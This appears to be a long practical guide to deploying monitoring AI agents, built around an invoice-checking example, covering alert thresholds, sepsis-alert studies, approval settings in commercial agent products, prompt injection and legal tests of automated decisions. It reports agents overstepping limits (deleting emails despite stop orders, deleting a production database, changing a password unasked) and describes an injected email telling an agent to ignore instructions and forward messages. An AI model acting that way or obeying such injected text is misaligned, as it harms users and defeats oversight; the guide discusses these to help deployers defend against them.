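This formula generalizes the earlier rule, p × L > c. In that rule, checking an invoice cost c whether or not the invoice was bad, so a correct flag had a net benefit of L − c and a needless one cost c. Substituting these values into the formula gives the same threshold as before, c / L.

Suppose a correct flag now brings a net benefit of £500 and a needless one costs £5 (six minutes of a clerk's time at £50 an hour). The threshold is 5 / 505, or about 1%, so the company should be willing to check roughly 100 good invoices to find one bad one.

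The threshold should vary with the invoice. It is 0.01% if the net benefit of stopping a forged bill is £50,000, and 12.5% if the net benefit is only £35. With a single cut-off, the clerk would spend time checking small bills while some large ones went through unchecked.

Both numbers are easy to get wrong. B should include only what the flag changes. In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang and colleagues call for evidence of what would have happened without the intervention. If half the suppliers who bill twice would notice and refund the money anyway, a flag on a double bill is worth about half of what it appears to be. C includes the interruption as well as the time spent on the flag, so it's lower for an item in a daily list than for an alert that interrupts other work. Participants in Oh and colleagues' study would accept correct help only 27% of the time if it competed with what they were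 doing, but would accept help that needed some correction 98% of the time if it arrived after the agent had worked in the background overnight.

The agent's probabilities also have to be calibrated, so that about one in twenty of the invoices it rates as 5% likely to be bad turn out to be bad. A language model will readily produce a percentage, but it isn't guaranteed to be calibrated. With a threshold of 1%, the agent would have to tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, and verifying that it can do so takes a lot of past cases. A company can avoid this problem by using the agent's score only to rank invoices and choosing the cut-off from results on past ones.

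### How correct flags swamp a reviewer

The full month has 10,000 invoices, 100 of them bad, and the agent could run at either of two settings. The looser setting has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, compared with 80% and 1% for the stricter one. The clerk spends six minutes on every flag.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Bad invoices flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Bad invoices missed | 10 | 20 |
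| Good invoices flagged | 495 | 99 |
| Precision | about 15% | about 45% |
| Review time per month | 58.5 hours | 17.9 hours |

More than five out of six flags are false because the 5% false alarm rate applies to 9,900 good invoices, while the 90% recall applies to only 100 bad ones. To reach even 50% precision with the same recall, the agent would need a false alarm rate of about 0.9%.

A deployer cannot carry precision over from one setting to another where problems are rarer. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 61% precision in *ProAgentBench*, where about half the moments called for help. Those figures imply that it flagged around 52% of the moments that didn't. By the same calculation, an agent that performed this way on the company's invoices would flag 81 of the bad ones and more than 5,100 of the good ones, so its precision would be about 1.5%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for invoices,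 since the researchers deliberately chose harmless moments that were hard to tell apart from those that called for help.

The looser setting is better by the threshold rule. It produces 406 more flags, of which ten, or about 2.5%, are correct, and this is above the 1% threshold. The correct flags bring in £5,000 and the incorrect ones waste £1,980 of the clerk's time, for a gain of £3,020. The company should use the looser setting if it can pay for another 40 hours of careful checking.

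But suppose the clerk has other duties and can spare only an hour a day, or 20 hours a month, which is enough for 200 checks. Under the stricter setting, the clerk gets through all 179 flags and finds 80 bad invoices. The clerk finds fewer under the looser setting, because there is time to check only 200 of the 585 flags. If they come in no particular order, those 200 include about 31 bad invoices.

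The threshold rule doesn't account for this because it is applied to each invoice separately and charges a fixed £5 for a needless flag, as if the company could always buy another six minutes of the clerk's time at that price. When the clerk's day is full, a needless flag also displaces a useful check, which costs far more than £5. The cost rises further if a long run of false flags leads the clerk to check less carefully, which is the approval fatigue discussed later.

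In an extreme case, an agent that could not distinguish good invoices from bad ones would give each invoice the overall 1% chance of being bad. With B at £500 and C at £5, that is just above the exact threshold of 0.99%, so the agent should flag all 10,000. By this calculation, the company would gain £500, but the checking would take 1,000 hours, which is more than one clerk could do.

Ranking the queue solves part of the problem. If the clerk starts with the most likely and most expensive cases, the 200 checks under the looser setting should find about as many bad invoices as the stricter setting would. The clerk can check the others when there is time. The company still has to decide beforehand whether the agent pays or holds an invoice that nobody checks, because otherwise the outcome will depend on how long the queue is.

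Another option is to limit how often an agent can interrupt. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested such a limit on eight models doing customer-service tasks. Allowing an agent one to three questions per task cut the burden on the user by 36–73%, and the agents kept 86–94% of the task score they achieved with unlimited questions. When the agent also checked each question against a memory of earlier answers, the burden fell by a further 13%. These questions came up during tasks the user had requested, so the percentages may not hold for flags. Once an agent had used up its questions, it carried on without asking. An invoice agent that did this might release a forged invoice because it had already reached its limit. It would be safer to limit only the alerts that interrupt the clerk and put all other flags in the queue.

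Moving the cut-off always trades missed problems against false flags, but an agent that is better at telling bad invoices from good ones can reduce both. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a small separate model to decide when to wake the language model and which files or web pages to point it to. With Qwen3-8B as the language model, precision on a test of desktop assistance rose from 15% to 57%, while recall fell from 99% to 97%.

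Most of the improvement apparently came from the better context and instructions rather than the timing. When the researchers woke the language model at every event but left the rest of the system in place, the average score across 14 models fell by just 3.2 points, compared with a total gain of 16.7. For the invoice agent, access to the supplier's delivery records may reduce false flags more than any adjustment to the cut-off.

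### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals faced the same problem before language-model agents existed. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. Epic, an American supplier of hospital record systems, built a model that repeatedly scored patients' risk of sepsis and could alert staff when the score passed a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had published a thorough evaluation of it.

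*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709. Recall was therefore 33% and precision 12%, with a false alarm rate of about 17%.

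Adjusting the alert threshold would not have fixed Epic's sepsis model. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Epic's own documents had reported 76% to 83%. A lower threshold would have overwhelmed staff with alerts, and a higher one would have missed even more patients.

Doctors had also noticed many of the 843 cases themselves. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert. Those 183 patients come closest in the study to representing the benefit B in Horvitz's rule, because the alert might have changed what happened to them.

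These results describe the original model, which Epic overhauled in 2022. Epic also advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it, which addresses one likely cause of the poor performance. Even a modest model can evidently help when its alerts go to people who are ready to act on them. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of the original model in a Cleveland emergency department, where doctors and pharmacists received alerts for only some patients. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them.

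Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that earlier tests might have been too favourable because some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis came from records showing that doctors were already worried. When they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

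An invoice test can go wrong in this way. Suppose a company tests its agent on last year's double bills, and the supplier records now contain the refunds. The agent will find the double bills easily, but only because the records include refunds that suppliers issued after someone else had found the errors.

### Before the agent goes live

A company can learn most of what it needs to know by running the agent silently, with nobody acting on its flags.

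1. **Write down what the agent should flag.** The list should include the exceptions that an experienced clerk carries in their head, such as a supplier that always bills in two parts. The agent is unlikely to ask. In tests of eight leading agents by Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Now, Use Later*, knowing a user's unstated preference raised success on later tasks by 62 to 77 percentage points, but instructions to ask about such preferences recovered at most 15.5% of that gain.

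2. **Replay past invoices as they stood on the day.** Remove refunds, complaints and anything else that arrived later. Use every invoice from the chosen period, because a test set with equal numbers of good and bad ones will make precision look far too high. Run the whole agent, with the harness and settings it will have in use, and run it more than once, since its answers may vary.

3. **Measure recall on problems the company already knows about.** Audits, disputes and recovered payments are good places to find them. About 100 bad invoices give a usable estimate: if the agent flags 90 of them, its true recall is probably between 83% and 94%. If it flags 18 out of 20, the range is 70% to 97%. This measure favours familiar problems, so add some realistic test invoices with faults that nobody has caught before.

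4. **Have someone check a random sample of what the agent did not flag.** This is the only way to find problems that both the agent and the company missed, and it takes a larger sample than most people expect. If 300 unflagged invoices all turn out to be good, up to 1% of the rest could still be bad, which is more than 90 invoices a month. A clean sample of 3,000 brings that down to about nine.

5. **Choose the cut-off from the results.** For each possible setting, work out the bad invoices caught, the bad invoices missed and the hours of review. Compare the hours with the time the clerk really has. If the company can't accept the number missed at a workload the clerk can manage, it needs more review time or a better agent.

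6. **Run it silently on new invoices for a few weeks, then switch the flags on.** This tests things a replay can't, such as whether the agent wakes when an invoice arrives and whether its warning would come before the payment. After that, keep sampling the unflagged invoices, and repeat the replay whenever the provider changes the model or the harness. Once the agent is live, the clerk's responses will show its precision day by day, but only the sample will show its recall.

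## Choosing which actions need approval

An agent that catches 90 of the month's 100 bad invoices can still do a lot of damage if it pays a forged bill or accuses an honest supplier of fraud. For each possible action, the deployer has to decide whether the agent may act alone (allowed), must wait for approval (ask first) or cannot act at all (blocked). Some products let users make this choice themselves. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of someone who always lets Claude read their calendar but wants to approve each invitation before it goes out.

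### Sorting the actions

Whether an action can be undone usually matters most in deciding if it needs approval. The clerk can lift a mistaken hold in seconds, but nobody can unsend an email, and money transferred to a fraudster may be gone for good. Even a reversible action can do lasting harm if nobody notices the mistake in time. If the agent puts an invoice in the wrong folder, the clerk might move it back the next day, or might not find it until two months later, when the supplier threatens to stop deliveries.

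The amount of money at risk depends on how often an agent repeats an action as well as on the size of each one. A mistaken refund of £40 is trivial, but an agent that makes the same mistake 500 times overnight costs the company £20,000. A limit on single payments therefore needs a limit on the daily total alongside it.

It also matters who bears the risk. A company can risk its own money more freely than someone else's. A supplier who waits three weeks because of a mistaken hold, for example, never agreed to take that risk.

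An agent's conclusions are only as reliable as the evidence it can check, however confident it sounds. If the order, the delivery note and the invoice agree on quantity and price, the company almost certainly owes the money. But the agent can't confirm by email that a new bank account belongs to the supplier, because a fraudster who has taken over the supplier's email can send any confirmation the agent requests. Someone has to phone the supplier on a number the company already had.

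The rule for flags has a counterpart for approvals. Asking is worthwhile when

q × r × H > c

where q is the probability that the action is wrong, r the chance that the reviewer would catch the error, H the harm this would prevent, and c the cost of the review. Under the stricter of the two settings tested earlier, the agent flags 179 invoices, 80 of them bad, and leaves 20 bad ones among the other 9,821. If a bad invoice costs £500, paying a flagged one without a check loses about £220 on average, while paying an unflagged one loses about £1. A check costs £5. It would be worth asking about the flagged invoices even if the clerk caught only half the errors. Asking about all the others would take 982 hours a month and wouldn't pay even if the clerk never missed anything.

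However, the average understates the expected loss on large invoices. If the whole amount is at risk, a 0.2% chance that an invoice is bad justifies a £5 check on any invoice above about £2,500, even when nothing looks wrong. The limit in the table is a little lower.

| Action by the invoice agent | Main reason | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and supplier records, add a note to the clerk's queue | Changes nothing outside the queue | Allowed |
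| Hold a payment for up to two working days and tell the clerk | Easy to undo, though a longer hold would hurt the supplier | Allowed |
| Pay an unflagged invoice under £2,000 that matches the order, the delivery note and the account on file | Good evidence, small loss | Allowed, up to a daily total |
| Pay any other invoice | The money is hard to recover | Ask first |
| Send a query to a supplier | Nobody can unsend it, and it reaches an outsider | Ask first |
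| Change a supplier's bank details | The agent cannot verify them, and every later payment depends on them | Blocked |
| Delete invoices or its own activity log | Destroys the evidence of a mistake | Blocked |

The agent has more freedom to stop a payment than to make one, because a mistaken hold usually does less harm than a mistaken transfer. "Blocked" applies only to the agent. When a supplier changes banks, the clerk can still update the record after phoning them.

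A deployer should also consider what an agent could do by combining its allowed actions. An agent that could both edit bank details and pay small invoices to the account on file could send money to anyone, even though neither permission looks alarming by itself.

### The rules in dots, Duet and Claude Ship

OpenAI leaves much of this choice to users. Digital Trends reports that a dot's Custom Rules specify which actions it can take on its own, which need approval and which it can never take. Users cannot relax every rule, though. iDNES.cz's *OpenAI představila Dots. Pomocníka, který vás téměř nebude potřebovat* reports that a dot always needs consent to change a password or permanently delete data. Clubic's *Claude Duet, l’agent IA d’Anthropic qui prépare vos journées de travail* mentions that Meta's Muse changed a tester's password without permission before its launch in September.

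According to International Business Times Australia, Anthropic's Duet asks before it sends messages, makes payments, signs documents or deletes anything. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) limits the messages to "potentially sensitive" ones. Duet may therefore send some emails without asking, so a business owner who expects to see every email before it leaves may want to test it with a harmless message first.

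Duet's request for approval shows the action, its destination and its content, including any recipients. The request is handled outside the model, so nothing the agent reads can grant approval. Duet is not allowed to trade securities, move money between bank accounts or get into someone else's account, even if the user approves. Such bans protect users from their own mistakes, since a tired or deceived user might well approve a transfer.

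An approval can cover one action or a series. Duet needs a new approval for every payment and every account it creates. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature for dots, similarly has the user confirm each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan. But Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that once a user approves a saved login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. While it is signed in, only the dot's other rules limit what it does in the account.

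An approval rule for a category such as "payments" can also miss refunds, which send money out too. The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet* describes approval of each purchase that Duet makes through Link, a digital wallet, but lists refunds among the business functions that Duet reaches through a separate connection. A shop owner should find out whether Duet asks for approval before issuing a refund.

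Teams using Claude Ship, which Anthropic launched on 23 November, write their own approval rules. The product reviews pull requests, which are proposed code changes, in three parts. Code Review looks for problems, PR Steward fixes them, and Claude Approvals decides whether a change can go ahead under the team's policy. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) notes that PR Steward cannot approve or merge anything. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that a change can become part of the team's software without human involvement if the policy permits it and the team has switched on automatic merging.

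The policy is a plain-language file stored with the code, so everyone on the team can read it and see when it changed. A person should have to approve any edit to that file. Otherwise, an agent could propose a looser policy and then approve it. *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* (Spargo, 2026) describes how Anthropic sorts its own changes by risk. Changes to written instructions may need no human reviewer once automated checks pass, ordinary product changes may need one, and the riskiest may need two.

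Anthropic says its Claude Code team merged more than twice as many pull requests in September as in June, while the share it later reverted (undid) fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the number of reverted changes could still have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, there would have been 20% more reverted changes (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The team also reverts only the faults it notices. Claude's review was one layer of a broader process, so the figures don't isolate the effect of letting Claude approve changes. Anthropic warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*.

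### What read-only work still allows

During its read-only proactive research, a dot can also save private notes, but it cannot send messages to other people, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer. Search Engine Journal, quoting OpenAI's help page, reports that Custom Rules cannot override these limits. A fixed rule makes sense here because nobody has asked for the work and there may be nobody watching it. If the dot misunderstands an email, the mistake affects nothing else until a person or a later task relies on it.

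Disconnecting an app stops the dot from reading anything new, but the dot keeps the notes it has already saved. Search Engine Journal reported at the end of September that users could not view or edit individual memories. They could only reset the dot, which also deletes its conversations and scheduled tasks. Suppose the invoice agent worked this way and noted that a supplier had "confirmed" its new bank account, when the confirmation came from a fraudster. A month later the agent might rely on that note to recommend a payment, and the clerk would have no way to find the error. The clerk should be able to read the agent's notes, and each note should link to the email or record it is based on.

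A read-only agent can also do harm through its summaries. It can't pay a forged invoice, but if its summary leaves out the changed account number, a clerk may rely on the summary and pay the invoice. The agent's restrictions don't apply to that payment, because the clerk has full authority to make it.

Read-only access also doesn't protect confidentiality by itself. The agent may read salaries or medical details that it doesn't need, and on some systems reading can send information out. To fetch a web page, for example, a program sends the page's address to the site, and that address can contain text copied from a private document. A deployer should therefore ask what information can leave the company as well as what the agent can change.

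### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

In a prompt injection, someone places instructions for the agent in material that it is supposed to treat as information. Anthropic gives the example of an email telling an agent to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages in the inbox to an outside address. The attack can work because a language model receives both its deployer's instructions and the email as text, and has to work out which instructions to follow. People can usually tell that a sentence in a supplier's invoice isn't an order from their employer. Models are getting better at this but still make mistakes.

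Constant reading exposes an agent to more attacks. The invoice agent reads whatever arrives, so anyone who knows its address can send it a hostile message and keep trying. If each message had a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 would succeed is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who learned from the failures would have a higher chance.

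Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections, monitors for attacks and hires outsiders to test its defences, but says that even together these measures don't guarantee protection. Xcelcor reports that OpenAI has made a similar admission about instructions hidden in web pages. The deployer should therefore assume that an injection will occasionally succeed and limit what it could achieve. The invoice agent reads messages from strangers and has access to confidential supplier records. If it could also email any address, one successful injection could leak those records. If the harness lets it write only to addresses already on file, and only after the clerk has approved the text, the same injection would produce a strange draft that the clerk could reject.

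### Written rules and enforced rules

Many of the rules people give their agents are just written instructions. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggests telling a dot never to send a message until the user has approved its exact wording and recipients. It also recommends telling the dot that a budget is a spending limit, not authorisation to buy. These are good rules, and a model will probably follow them most of the time. But the article points out that giving a dot a privacy instruction isn't the same as restricting its access.

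Unlike a block in the harness, a rule in the prompt works only if the model follows it. The model may treat the current case as an exception. During a long task, the harness may also drop the rule when it shortens the earlier conversation to make room. In both cases the agent keeps working, and nobody receives an error message.

In 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted a Meta employee's emails despite orders to stop, and a coding agent deleted a company's production database, which holds the live data for a service. Neither agent could have deleted anything, whatever its reasoning, if its account had lacked permission to delete.

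The email case also shows that telling an agent to stop is unreliable. The order is only text, which the agent may not read until it has finished its current step and may not follow even then. A proper stop control ends the program or withdraws its access. The clerk should know where that control is, have it on their phone as well as at their desk, and test it before the agent goes live. Stopping the main agent may not be enough. Tom's Guide notes that after pausing a dot, the user may still have to stop its scheduled tasks and any work it has passed to other OpenAI products.

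Enforced rules also have weaknesses, because software applies them literally. A rule that sends payments over £2,000 to the clerk will pass two payments of £1,500 for the same delivery. A rule against the "delete" command won't stop the agent from overwriting a file with an empty one. Giving the agent an account that lacks the power in question is safer than listing every way to misuse that power. The company should also keep backups that the agent's account cannot reach. OpenAI uses several layers of protection for its own persistent agents, including sandboxing (confining a program to a restricted area), separate identities for agents and automatic review.

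Written rules are still useful where judgement matters, such as deciding whether a query to a supplier sounds rude. A rough guide is to enforce a rule in software if breaking it even once would be unacceptable.

### Letting software approve

Requiring approval for every action isn't safe either. Anthropic has found that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, and it said when explaining Duet's rules that "too many requests teach people to tap through them". Approving requests without reading them takes time and adds little protection.

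One remedy is for the agent to ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user reviews, edits and approves the plan before work begins, and can still intervene later. This would suit the invoice agent when it has to send the same query to thirty suppliers. It suits ongoing monitoring less well, because the agent cannot plan what to do about invoices that have not yet arrived.

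Another remedy is to have a second piece of software approve the less risky actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier does this, and The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports that Duet uses the same classifier for actions that don't go to the user. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before dots act.

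To judge such a check, a deployer needs to know what share of wrong actions it lets through and what share of sound ones it stops. Suppose the invoice agent proposes 1,000 actions a month, ten of them wrong, and the check misses 20% of the wrong ones and stops 1% of the sound ones. Two wrong actions get through, and about ten sound ones need a second look. A clerk who approved everything would let all ten wrong actions through. Spending six minutes on each proposal might allow the clerk to catch more than the software, but would take 100 hours a month.

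A deployer also needs to know what the check examines. Duet's check assesses whether an action matches the user's intent, and it runs outside the model doing the task so that hidden instructions are less likely to reach it. This should help when an injected email tells the agent to forward private messages, which the user doesn't want. It may not help when a supplier's bank details are forged, because the clerk does intend to pay the supplier, even though the money would go to the wrong person.

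### When the agent can stop asking

After a few months, the clerk may have approved hundreds of the agent's proposals without finding an error, and will reasonably wonder whether the approvals are still necessary. Suppose the record stands at 300 proposals and no errors. If the agent's true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a record would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the company can therefore rule out error rates above about 1% but not those below it. The agent may be perfect, or it may be wrong once in every 150 proposals and have been lucky.

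In general, the upper limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where n is the number of proposals. For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, so statisticians call this the rule of three. The earlier limits for clean samples of unflagged invoices come from the same rule. One error among the 300 proposals would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on how much harm an error would do. If the clerk would catch every error, approval is worth its cost, c, until the expected harm, p × H, falls below c. The company can use this threshold to work out how long a clean record each action needs before it drops approval.

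| Action | Cost of review | Harm from an error | Error rate it can accept | Clean proposals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a routine query to a supplier | £1.67 (two minutes) | £20 | about 8% | about 35 |
| Paying an invoice with £500 at risk | £5 | £500 | 1% | about 300 |
| Paying an invoice with £50,000 at risk | £5 | £50,000 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The agent could qualify to send routine queries without approval within weeks. For the largest payments, collecting 30,000 proposals would take 14 years, even if all 179 of the month's flagged invoices were that large. The company should treat the approval requirement for those payments as permanent.

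The calculation assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Three hundred correct proposals about £50 stationery bills are poor evidence about a £20,000 building contract, so the company needs a separate count for each kind of action and range of value. The record also becomes much weaker evidence when the provider replaces the model, when the company takes on a new type of supplier, or when fraudsters discover what the agent lets through. Errors can also cluster by supplier, so if all 300 invoices came from six regular suppliers, the record tells the company little about how the agent would handle invoices from others.

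The value of a clean record as evidence also depends on how well the clerk checked the proposals. If the clerk notices only half of the agent's errors, 300 apparently clean proposals rule out error rates above about 2%, not 1%. If the clerk approved them without looking, the record is no evidence of a low error rate.

A silent trial avoids part of this problem. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run Claude Approvals in an observe-only mode, in which it reports the decisions it would have made but approves nothing. The invoice company could do the same by recording the agent's recommendation, hiding it from the clerk until the clerk has decided, and then investigating each disagreement. The company should set the number of cases in advance, because even an agent with a 1% error rate will eventually get 300 in a row right if the trial continues until it does.

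A named person should decide when to move an action from "ask first" to "allowed". The change can begin with unflagged invoices under £200 and later extend to those under £2,000. The clerk should keep checking a random sample, and the harness should require approval again whenever the clerk finds a serious error in the sample or the provider changes the model.

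## Telling when a suggestion has become a decision

An agent may still be making the decisions even if a clerk has to approve every payment. The clerk may approve whatever the agent proposes, or run out of time before opening the proposal, while the permission settings remain on "ask first". To find out who is deciding, a company has to look at how the agent presents its suggestions and what happens when nobody responds to them.

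### The ladder of automation levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people operate remote-controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. The table paraphrases the levels in their best-known form, with examples from the invoice agent.

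| Level | What the computer does | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The clerk checks every invoice unaided |
| 2 | Offers all the options | Lists pay, hold, query and reject |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Offers pay or query |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommends paying, and the clerk makes the payment |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Pays when the clerk clicks "approve" |
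| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | Pays at five on Friday unless the clerk objects |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | Pays and lists the payment in a daily report |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if asked | Pays, and shows the payment if the clerk searches for it |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person if it chooses to | Pays, and reports only what it considers unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Pays, and the clerk has no way to step in |

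Levels 4 to 6 matter most here, because at each of them the system makes a single recommendation that a person can refuse. At level 4, a clerk who agrees still has to open the banking system and enter the amount and account number, and may notice while typing that the account is unfamiliar. At level 5, one click replaces those steps. The clerk has the same authority as before, but agreeing is now much easier than disagreeing.

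The clerk is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. Suppose the agent proposes 100 payments in a week, four of them wrong, and the clerk checks 70 by Friday and catches every error among them. The other 30 contain 1.2 wrong payments on average. At level 5 all 30 wait, so about 29 correct payments are late. At level 6 they all go out unchecked, and after ten such weeks the company has made about 12 wrong payments. Level 6 would do little harm for routine reminders to suppliers, but for large payments it comes close to letting the agent act alone whenever the clerk is busy.

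The objection period can also be shorter than it looks. A 24-hour period that starts at five on Friday afternoon leaves a reviewer who works Monday to Friday no working time to object. The harness should count only the reviewer's working hours and exclude any leave.

Sheridan's book also says that he and Verplank never meant the ladder as guidance on system design, a common complaint about it. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a framework for deciding what to automate and how far. They distinguished four kinds of work (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level of automation. They stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

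The revision better fits the invoice agent, which gathers and analyses almost everything by itself and leaves many of the choices to the clerk. The clerk chooses which invoices to pay, but only from those the agent's analysis has flagged.

### How the agent's ranking disposes of 385 invoices

At the looser of the two settings tested earlier, the agent flags 585 invoices a month, 90 of them bad, and the clerk has time to open 200. If the agent ranks them well, the top 200 contain about 80 of the bad ones and the remaining 385 contain about ten.

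Nobody has decided anything about those 385 invoices. If the company pays unopened invoices when they fall due, the ranking amounts to approval of all of them, including the ten bad ones, which cost about £5,000. If it holds them until someone looks, the ranking delays payment to about 375 honest suppliers. The manager who set the clerk's hours probably never thought of that as a decision about payments.

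The position of the line is also arbitrary. The invoices ranked 200th and 201st may have almost identical scores, but a person examines only the 200th. If the clerk is ill for a week and opens 150 invoices instead of 200, another 50 go unexamined even though the evidence about them hasn't changed.

Over several months, the same suppliers can keep ending up there. A small supplier with slightly untidy paperwork might rank around 300th every time. Under a "hold" rule, it would always be paid late, and no clerk would ever see its invoices and realise that they were fine.

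The company could pay for more checking, which was worth its cost in the earlier comparison of the two settings. If it can't, a named manager should at least set the rule for unopened invoices. The harness can move invoices up the queue as they wait. The clerk can also reserve 20 of the 200 checks for invoices picked at random from below the line. Those 20 would contain a bad invoice only about every second month, but over a year they would show whether the ranking was as good as the company believed.

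### Other ways a suggestion settles the matter

The agent can decide even more cases by not flagging them than by ranking. It doesn't flag 9,415 of the month's invoices, and it pays the small ones among them without asking. The clerk has no proposal to refuse in these cases, so they aren't included in any count of how often the clerk disagrees.

A single prepared option works differently, because the reviewer does see the case. Suppose an employee has four hours to deal with 60 proposals, each with a finished letter attached. Accepting one takes two minutes, while rejecting it means researching the case and writing a new letter, which takes 20. If the employee handles n cases in T minutes, and accepting takes a minutes and rejecting takes d, the number they can reject is at most

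(T − n × a) / (d − a)

which here is (240 − 120) / 18, or about 6.7. The employee can therefore reject no more than six of the 60 proposals, or 10%, however many are wrong. If the queue grows to 110, the limit falls to one. Nobody has told the employee to agree, but the workload leaves no time for anything else.

Pressure to agree can also be deliberate. A manager may ask employees for a written explanation only when they depart from the agent's recommendation. Employees then learn that agreeing is safe, because they can blame the agent if its recommendation was wrong. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, suggest that people may defer even without such pressure.

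Finally, a chain of small steps can lead to a result that nobody chose. The invoice agent notes that a supplier's bills are often irregular. Because of the note, it ranks the supplier's next invoices higher and holds each for two days, as it is allowed to do. It then drafts a query, which the clerk approves as routine. The annoyed supplier answers late, the agent adds "slow to respond" to its notes, and a few months later it recommends a different supplier to the purchasing department. A buyer approves the new supplier without knowing that the old one's poor record consists largely of the agent's holds and notes. To catch this, someone has to review a supplier's whole history from time to time, starting from the original invoices and emails.

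### Four legal tests

Lawmakers have also had to draw the line between a suggestion and a decision, and they have drawn it in different places. A health insurer's agent, for example, might read physiotherapy claims and recommend refusing 1,000 of them a month, with a draft letter for each. Employees with the authority to pay any claim might spend two minutes on each recommendation and change 20 of the 1,000.

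In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The leading ruling is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU). It is usually called SCHUFA, after a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts.

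A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

The CJEU rejected that argument and held that "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was too low. The score therefore played a "determining role", and calculating it was itself an automated decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion depends on a finding of fact about what banks did. If banks had often lent to people with low scores,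 the same calculation might not have counted as a decision.

The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a "preparatory act", SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to the applicant, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally don't have that information. A company that buys an agent's recommendations from a vendor could leave its customers in the same position.

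The physiotherapy insurer follows its agent in 98% of cases, which looks a lot like "almost all". If another company supplies the recommendations, the SCHUFA reasoning fits closely. If the insurer runs the agent itself, the argument about a gap is weaker, because the insurer is responsible for both the recommendation and the refusal. The dispute would then be about whether two minutes of an employee's time are enough to keep the refusal from being "solely" automated. If they aren't, Article 22 prohibits the refusal unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the patient's explicit consent. The conditions are stricter for health data, requiring explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

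Article 22 protects only individuals, so a self-employed plumber whose invoice the agent puts on hold might be able to rely on it, but a limited company could not. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make the contract exception easier to use, so deployers should check the current text before relying on the exception.

California's privacy regulations focus instead on the reviewer. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Under the definition of human involvement quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

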